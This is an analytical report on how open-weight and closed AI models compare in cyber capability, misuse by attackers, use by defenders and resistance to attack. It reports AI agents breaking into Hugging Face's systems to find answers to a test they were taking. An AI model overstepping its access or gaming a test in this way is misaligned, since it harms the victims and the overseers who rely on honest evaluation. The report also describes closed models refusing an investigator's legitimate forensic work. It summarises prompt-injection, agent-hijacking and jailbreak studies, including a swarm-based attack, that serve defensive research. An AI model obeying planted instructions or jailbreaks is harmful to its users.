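To combine results from several benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory, a method for marking school exams in which students may have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

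*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the full table of results. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, a model 400 points better would succeed about 91% of the time. Plotting ability against release date shows when closed models reached the open-weight model's level.

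The formula treats cyber ability as a single quantity, which is only roughly accurate. In the July table, GPT-5.5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises but clearly lower on ExploitBench. A model's combined score therefore depends on which benchmarks the tester includes. Kimi K3's score is especially uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

Another method estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Lyptus Research measured horizons with several public benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates, according to 4o4-ai.pages.dev, which reposts the newsletter Import AI. The best closed models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert a little over three hours, and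 GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

If the length of tasks that the best closed models can handle doubles every *d* months, a model *L* months behind can handle tasks 2^(−*L*/*d*) times as long. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so GLM-5's lag means it can handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can, or a little over an hour and a half.

None of these methods counts the time a developer keeps a finished model to itself. They also treat Mythos Preview's April release like any other, although most people could not use the model.

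### Why the estimates differ

| Open-weight model | Tester | Lag in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 | Internal cyber tests |
| GLM-5 | Lyptus | 5.7 | Time horizon |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 5 | Short cyber tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | More than 7 | The Last Ones |
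| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 4 | Combined cyber benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 | Short cyber tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Just under 7 | The Last Ones |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | About 4 | Cyber evaluation |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 | Epoch's cyber index |

The AISI rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

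Task length explains part of the spread. Both models that AISI tested in July were further behind on the cyber range than on short tasks. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The cause hardly matters when a model attacks on its own, but a human operator could take over the planning.

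The estimated lag also depends on the benchmark. CAISI and Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months and six to seven months behind, respectively. GLM-5.3 is unusually strong at writing exploits, so an index that gives more weight to other skills would place it further behind.

Token limits can matter even more than the choice of benchmark. When Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to agentlab-fun.pages.dev's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress, as much as the longest lag in the table. Some of the gain may be luck, since the model got a second try only at tasks it had failed. In AISI's tests, by contrast, each open-weight model still matched the same closed one after AISI raised the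 limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

Comparisons at equal token limits also leave out price. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, ten independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as the best closed models' chance in a single attempt. On a real network, however, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

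On AISI's tests, the lag between open-weight and closed models shortened from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The evidence since then doesn't show a further fall. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months for both GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. The lag also grows between open-weight releases. If an open-weight model released in August matches closed models from April, the lag is four months at release and eight months by December, unless a better open-weight model has come out.

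A shorter lag does not always mean a smaller difference in ability. If open-weight models lag by eight months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, open-weight models can handle tasks half as long as closed ones can. The same is true if both numbers fall to four months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 in February 2026, and that newer closed models have surpassed even the faster trend. GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind and still score less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench because closed models had made a large jump in those four months.

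### Small models and narrowed searches

Some security researchers think the software around a model, often called scaffolding, matters as much as the model. Scaffolding divides the work into steps, gives the model tools and checks its answers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models alone understates the risk, because an attacker uses the whole system. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, sells cyber services to the government and wants it to spend more on them, but the argument is sound. If scaffolding can make up for a weaker model, a cheap open-weight model might find flaws that seem to require a frontier one.

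A test by the Israeli company A Security supports this view. The company gave seven models the same 100 leads on possible flaws in web applications. It had built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. Each application environment contained 14 real flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost open-weight model, found 93% of them in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. Each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek, compared with $9.54 with Gemini and $31.85 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

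The best model was only one flaw ahead in accuracy, since 93% of the 14 flaws is 13 and 86% is 12. Each model had only three runs. The difference in cost was much larger, but A Security left out the cost of finding the leads.

Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Specialists provided the human attention, so a beginner might not get the same result.

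The main objection to tests that give a model the right lead, or the right file, is that the tester has already done the hardest part. Suppose a project has 10,000 files and one contains a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 80% of the time when it reads that file, and wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of harmless files. It looks excellent when given only the flawed file, but on the whole project it raises about 500 false alarms, which somebody has to check. A model with the same detection rate and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise only about 10, yet it would do no better on a test that uses only the flawed file.

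Scaffolding can partly address the objection, because a program can automatically run each suspected attack and discard those that do nothing. This is easy for flaws that make software crash, but the CyberGym figures show that a crash is often not a new flaw, so people still have to check the results. Neither the A Security test nor the GLM-5.3-Flash experiment required a small model to search a large program from scratch, so they are good evidence that cheap models can confirm and exploit flaws but weak evidence that they can find them unaided.

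A published fix sometimes shows attackers where a flaw is before every user has installed the update. Epoch AI tested whether the full-sized GLM-5.3 could exploit this. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the model had access to public code changes and built working attacks on all six Firefox releases in the test. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. Each also relied on an unpublished flaw that the model found itself. Mozilla fixed that flaw after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

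## Reported cases of attackers and defenders using open-weight models

Government agencies and security companies have described a few cases in which attackers used open-weight models. In most, the attackers chose cheap models over the most capable ones, and investigators could not always identify the model. The best-documented emergency use of an open-weight model was by a defender. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to do much of the work.

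### The first cases, in 2025

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found that someone was emailing government officials malware, which it named LAMEHUG. Most malware carries its instructions inside it, but LAMEHUG sent written descriptions of each step to an open-weight coding model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and received computer commands in return. Security Affairs' *LameHug* quotes CERT-UA as linking the activity to the hacking group APT28 "with a moderate level of confidence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, Russian special services control that group.

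APT28's malware used Qwen to write commands for exploring infected computers and stealing data. The group had done both for years without a language model, so the case looks more like an experiment than a new ability. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service, which could have cut off the requests, rather than through a copy the attackers ran themselves.

MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack methods, describes LAMEHUG as the first known malware to query language models during an attack. MITRE attributes the malware to APT28 without repeating CERT-UA's qualification. It also lists PROMPTSTEAL as another name for the same program, so treating reports under the two names as separate cases would count one attack twice.

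A month later, in August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment) to use a generative AI model. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own machines. Researchers at New York University then said that PromptLock was their own prototype, so there was no victim or criminal to identify, and ESET corrected its account. Unlike LAMEHUG, PromptLock needed no outside company to supply the model, and ESET learned of it only because a copy had reached VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site.

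### Cheap models in the attacks of 2026

The most specific evidence about state-linked groups comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm that obtained hackers' scripts and logs. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* names three groups that TeamT5 studied. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and Teleboyi used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi used a Chinese model, which the researchers said was "likely DeepSeek", to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

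TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. AI could explain the increase, but the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often, and researchers who look harder for attacks find more of them. The firm's account of which models hackers prefer is better supported. Hackers chose DeepSeek over more capable Chinese models because it was cheap to run, fairly powerful and rarely refused requests. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks that used Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for them.

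Researchers at the US security company Palo Alto Networks found a Chinese criminal running DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program. Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* reports that the agent chose its own targets. It failed against one kind of software and then against another, but it did in minutes a search that would normally take a person many hours.

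ARTEX, the most widely reported attack tool of 2026, can run on open-weight or closed models. It is a program in which several agents test a network's defences with little human direction. A Chinese engineer published it in the summer for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. Its code is open-source, but it has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. On 13 November the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reported that Chinese models, predominantly DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. The FBI gave much the same reasons as TeamT5: ability, low cost and a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as a security test.

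The engineer took down the original in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

The FBI's finding describes attackers' installations as a group and does not establish which model any particular attack used. In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Microsoft attributed a second campaign, against the US software company ConnectWise and its customers, to a China-aligned group it calls Storm-0940. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft as saying ARTEX can "use any AI model". The security company CrowdStrike reported that another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. These attributions concern the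 groups and the tool, and are not evidence that the attackers used an open-weight model.

Accounts of the ConnectWise attack also show how a case can be overstated. The FBI's alert first described "access to" more than 2,250 customer organisations. The version reproduced six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers to attempted sign-ins, which agrees with Microsoft's account. Microsoft added that most of the group's targeting had failed, although it had gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations.

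Google's threat intelligence group reported another mixed case on 16 November. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes a framework called exploit_agent, which uses several AI models to find and exploit flaws without a person directing each step. Google's team had not previously seen attackers automate the whole process. A system that sends different steps to different models is hard to count as either an open-weight or a closed case.

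Some attackers do not pay for their models. Amazon ran decoy systems that captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. In the largest campaign, attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to run the inference for further theft. Amazon attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China. Stolen keys complicate the argument that price draws attackers to open-weight models, because they let an attacker use an expensive closed model at someone else's expense. The host can see the traffic, but its records attribute it to the customer whose key was stolen.

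Where investigators identified the model, attackers seem to have wanted the same things from an agent model as other customers. DeepSeek's cheap Flash model, for example, was also popular on Vercel's gateway. Tests of the strongest open-weight models are therefore a better guide to what attackers could do than to what they were doing in 2026.

### Why abuse of closed models is easier to see

Closed models appear often in the public record because their developers investigate their own customers. Cybernews' *Foreign threat actors adopting ChatGPT to bolster “old playbook” of attacks* reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Some of these networks also used tools from DeepSeek and Anthropic. OpenAI found no sign that its models had given these users abilities they could not have got elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped an espionage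 campaign in which attackers used an agent to coordinate the stages of an intrusion. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google reported in February 2026 that state-backed groups had come to treat language models as essential tools. Google also shut down repeated attempts to misuse Gemini.

In each of these cases the developer knew which model was involved because the traffic passed through its service. Even Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the wider field, draws partly on Gemini, along with the group's research and the incidents that Google's Mandiant consultants investigate. Outsiders learn that an attacker used a self-hosted model only if other evidence reveals it.

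| Case | How the model came to light |
|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Investigators recovered the malware and saw which service it contacted |
| PromptLock | A copy reached a public malware-scanning site |
| Groups that TeamT5 studied | Researchers obtained the attackers' scripts and logs |
| Attack on a Western think tank with help from ChatGPT | The attackers' screenshots were on a public shared drive |
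| ARTEX installations | Analysts examined systems that the attackers controlled |
| Networks that OpenAI disrupted | OpenAI had its own account records |

Apart from OpenAI's cases, most of these discoveries depended on a mistake or luck. A careful group that ran a downloaded model on its own machines and kept its logs private would probably leave no sign of which model it had used.

The size of this effect can be large. Suppose attackers use closed models in *a* attacks and self-hosted models in *b*. Let *c* and *h* be the chances that each kind of attack becomes public with its model identified. Then

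reported closed cases / reported self-hosted cases = (*a* / *b*) × (*c* / *h*).

If attackers used closed and self-hosted models in 1,000 attacks each, and 5% of the closed-model attacks but only 0.5% of the self-hosted ones came to light, the public would hear of 50 closed-model cases and 5 self-hosted ones. It would hear of the same numbers if attackers used closed models in 1,000 attacks and self-hosted models in 100, and 5% of both came to light. Nobody has measured what share of either kind comes to light, so the true ratio can't be calculated from the reported one.

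Evidence from attackers' own computers is similarly skewed towards users of cloud-based models. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected the prompt logs that tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on the machines that run them. Cloud-based models produce most of these logs. In one log, an attacker switched from a model that refused a task to an uncensored one that did it. Uncensored models are usually open-weight models that someone has retrained to stop refusing. If attackers often switch in this way, the developers of the models that refuse see the failed attempts but not the later successes.

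Sellers' descriptions are also unreliable. Criminals advertised a toolkit called Xanthorox as a custom-built, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. A count based on criminal advertising would have recorded this closed-model case as open-weight.

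The cases indicate that both state-linked groups and criminals use open-weight models, and that DeepSeek's low price and weak safeguards attract them. Most of the published cases involve hosted models or leave the hosting unclear. LAMEHUG used a hosting company, and ARTEX is built to connect to outside providers. If attackers bought their DeepSeek tokens from DeepSeek or another host, that company could have seen the requests and closed the accounts. Cheap access and weak enforcement would then explain those attacks better than the fact that anyone can download the weights. For the largest group of cases, this remains unknown because the FBI did not specify whether the attackers ran the models themselves.

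The reported cases cannot show what share of AI-assisted attacks uses open-weight models or whether that share is rising, and they give little information about how many attacks would have happened without AI. Most of the reported groups were active before they began using AI models. Anthropic found that the attackers it reported in November 2025 stood out for the software they had built around the model, not for the number of techniques they used. An attacker could connect similar software to an open-weight model.

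### Hugging Face's investigation

From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company then closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

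To find out what the intruder had done, staff had to examine a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent it to closed models through the developers' commercial services. The log contained many real attack commands, and the services' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's later technical report, the models "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it.

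The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Agents built on the model put the intruder's actions in order, listed the credentials it had touched, collected traces that could help identify the intrusion, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The estimate is relative to the usual pace of such work, so it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would have compared with a closed model that agreed to do the analysis.

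GLM-5.2's part in the defence was narrower than some later accounts suggest. Hugging Face has not said that the model detected the intrusion, and analysis of the log began after the alert. The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents* does credit GLM-5.2 with helping engineers work out how to lock the agents out. The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so slow human response may have contributed more to the damage than the choice of model. The company changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day.

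OpenAI, which had no reason to flatter the response, confirmed that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun reconstructing it with open-source models when OpenAI's staff made contact. The facts of the investigation are well supported, but Hugging Face benefits from the wider lesson it draws, because it runs the largest public library of open models. In July it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later led a march for open models in San Francisco and met lawmakers in Washington.

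The case also shows the risk of guessing which model an attacker used. On 16 July, Hugging Face had the full log but still could not tell whether the intruder had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were responsible. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) lists signs that pointed to an AI agent, such as repeating actions that had already worked. Such signs do not necessarily identify the model behind the agent.

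Not every victim could respond as Hugging Face did, because it owns suitable servers and employs people who know how to run large models. One reader who commented on the disclosure wondered whether a small company would need a server with eight data-centre processors, and another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2. A company with neither could buy access to the model from a host. This would probably avoid the refusals but would send the log to a third party.

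### Refusals and approved access

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests to its main model and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, because this catches more of the harmful ones. The company made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June it added a stricter classifier, which it acknowledged would flag more harmless coding and debugging work. Hugging Face's investigation took place about two weeks later.

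The filters also let attackers through. Cisco Talos found that most of the attackers in its logs persuaded closed models to help, often by simply claiming to have permission. This is compatible with Hugging Face's experience, because Talos's logs cover several products over a period of time, while Hugging Face submitted thousands of attack records at once to services with recent, strict filters. Talos's sample probably also underrepresents attackers who were refused and went elsewhere. But a filter that sees only text cannot reliably identify who wrote it, so it can block an honest investigator whose text looks more suspicious than a careful criminal's.

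Restricted-access programmes address this by checking the customer instead of the text. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a small number of trusted partners access to the company's strongest cyber models for defence. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI runs a Trusted Access programme and offers its Daybreak model to approved partners. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

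These programmes help only organisations that have already joined. Hugging Face entered Trusted Access after the investigation, as part of its settlement with OpenAI. A hospital or a small software company may not think to apply before an attack, and may not qualify if it applies. Developers keep the programmes small for good reason, since each new member gives attackers another account to try to steal.

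### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would cut off every customer from both models, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models were not affected.

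The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The government had let some approved US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including international ones. A foreign bank or power company in the programme could therefore lose a defensive tool because of a US government decision unrelated to its own conduct.

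The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the weaknesses Fable 5 had identified, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order took a tool away from defenders while anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 kept the ability that had caused concern. However, Anthropic was contesting the order and so had an incentive to present the finding as minor.

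The suspension probably did little harm to defenders, because few customers could have come to depend on a three-day-old model. A similar order against a model that security teams had used for a year would be much more disruptive. Customers could still use Anthropic's Opus models or a competitor's, but changing models during an incident would require new prompts and tests, and the new model might refuse requests that the old one accepted.

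Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a defender has already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute counts this among the benefits of such models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A government could still make it illegal for a company to use a particular model. A defender that relies on a host also depends on that host continuing to offer the model, although it can usually move to another host.

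### Keeping incident data private

An incident log can contain passwords, customers' information and details of the victim's defences. Hugging Face counted confidentiality as a second advantage of running GLM-5.2 itself, because the attacker data, including the credentials in it, stayed on its systems. The benefit was smaller for the credentials than for the rest of the log, since the company was replacing the affected ones anyway. A description of its internal network's layout would remain sensitive for much longer.

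The strictest safeguards can conflict with this need. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and stop attempts to get around the model's restrictions. It acknowledged that the change had real drawbacks with customers. An investigator who used Fable 5 would leave a copy of the evidence with Anthropic for that time, and might need permission from clients or lawyers first. Using an open-weight model through a host that promises not to store text is a compromise, but the data still leaves the victim's systems.

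A defender that keeps its data private by running the model itself must still trust the model's output and the software around it.

### What closed tools offer defenders

Closed models still lead on hacking tests, and a defender searching for flaws in its own software would want the best model available. But ordinary customers cannot buy the unfiltered versions that testers use, so the advantage is largest for members of restricted programmes. A company outside them may find a weaker model more useful if the stronger one refuses the task. Hacking tests also don't measure how well a model reads logs, and a model several months behind may be good enough for that.

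Closed suppliers can also provide more than a model. Google's AI Threat Defense combines Gemini with security software from its Wiz business, a system that repairs flaws automatically, and intelligence from Mandiant's investigators. A company without a security team would find it hard to build an equivalent around an open-weight model. Even Hugging Face, which had the skills, brought in outside forensic specialists. Some of the evidence defenders need comes from companies that run large services, as when Microsoft traced sign-in attempts against ConnectWise's customers.

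A developer that monitors its service can protect people who are not its customers. When it finds an attacker, it can close the account, warn victims and improve its filters, as OpenAI did with the networks it disrupted. No one can do this for a model running on an attacker's own machine. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has argued that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". According to Cybernews, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, replied that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. His reply concerns flaws in the models and the systems around them. It doesn't address misuse, since seeing a model's weights does not help anyone find the criminal running it.

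Monitoring by closed developers also has gaps. OpenAI has said that its security team noticed unusual activity by its agents internally. But according to a Reuters account that Forlini cites, OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, three days after the attack had ended.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that open access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely where attackers have a strong advantage, and wants each model rigorously tested before release to settle the question. Hugging Face's experience is weak evidence against this view because the open-weight model helped only one well-equipped victim, after a break-in. The model was useful partly because it accepted material that closed services rejected, which attackers would also value.

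Defenders can use both open-weight and closed models. Hugging Face advised other defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before an incident, and it also joined OpenAI's programme for approved users.

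## Tests of the security of open-weight models in deployment

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model has to do the maintenance that would be included if it bought access to a closed model.

| Job | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model on the user's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the software that runs the model | Developer | User |
| Keeping and reading logs | Developer, plus the customer for its own application | User |
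| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | Developer, plus anything the customer adds | Nobody, unless the user adds a filter |
| Updating the model | Developer | User, who must download and test each new version |
| Retiring the model | Developer, who sets a date | User, with no deadline |

A host patches its own machines and decides when to stop offering the model, but it might not filter anything. According to Cybernews, Mazin Gilbert, who defends open models, also thinks the business deploying a model is responsible for securing the system around it.

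This division of work complicates comparisons between open-weight and closed models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to manipulation, it ran the closed models with the filters ordinary customers get and the open-weight models without added filters, as a self-hosting company might. The results fairly reflect what each buyer receives, but they don't show how much of the closed models' advantage comes from the filters.

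### Planted instructions

An agent that reads email, web pages or files may come across instructions that an outsider has planted there. If the agent follows them, the outsider can make it send out data or run programs without logging in. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models alongside GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS and Claude Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The evaluation grouped models by country, not by whether their weights were open, and its American group included the open-weight GPT-OSS. The US commerce secretary used the evaluation to argue that relying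 on foreign AI is dangerous.

Gray Swan, a US company that tests AI security, got a broader result from a public contest. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this in its final answer. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

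The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks, or nearly all of them for models that could not read images, against every model. Open-weight models were generally weaker than Claude, GPT and Grok, but so were some closed ones:

- Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B fell for 53% of the attacks.
- Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier fell for 51%.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 45%.
- Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 fell for 30% with reasoning on and 35% with it off.
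- Claude Opus 4.5 fell for 2.5%.

More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the same point. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to attacks, which could be due to chance. They think a developer's training methods matter more.

GLM-5.2 seemed to break the pattern in July 2026. CAISI put agents in a simulated office, planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and chose the best of 31 public attacks for each model. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated attacker that adapted its text to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones, though this second test covered only one attacker goal and one type of planted text.

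A much stronger adaptive attacker almost erased the difference between open-weight models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text in the booking system's reply to make the agent record blood pressure readings in a health app. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

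| Model | Weights | 150 attempts, weakest attacker | 150 attempts, strongest attacker | Up to 320 attempts, strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 6 | 1 | 1 |

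Google designed the test and tested no closed models except its own, so the result doesn't show how Claude or GPT would perform. But Google turned off the separate defences that normally surround Gemini, so its test is a closer comparison of the models themselves than CAISI's. It also collected its starting strategies by practising on an older Gemini model, which probably didn't help Gemini's scores. The improvement from Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash suggests that a developer can greatly improve resistance from one version to the next. If so, the open-weight models' low scores may reflect their developers' priorities more than the publication of their weights.

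The planted tasks were also harmless. A model that obeys an odd but harmless instruction might still refuse to steal a password, so the 1% figure may understate how safe the open-weight models are in practice. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can build a harmful action from harmless steps. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

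Many comparisons that favour closed models use very small open ones. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of attacks on AI-written compliance documents, found average success rates of 84% to 90% against three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 55.8% against the older GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. The result matters to companies that run small models on cheap hardware, but it is weak evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are far larger.

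Users can add protection to any model, though some kinds work much better than others. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (*INFUSE*, 2026) gave 19 open-weight and closed models realistic command-line jobs and hid instructions in the files and program output they would read. On a particularly vulnerable subset, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without defences. Separate safety classifiers, built mainly for chat, reduced this only to about 44%. Stronger written instructions to the agent reduced it to 14.3%, but certain models then did their jobs less well. A self-hosting company that adds only an off-the-shelf filter may get little benefit.

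### Harmful requests

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the models from their weights, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results.

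Newer open-weight models refuse most direct requests for harmful help, but simple attacks can still bypass the safeguards of some of them. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the AI safety group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three simple attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field. The quickest took about 15 minutes and reused a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, V3.2. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro helped with 0.3% of direct requests but up to 99.4% of requests under attack.

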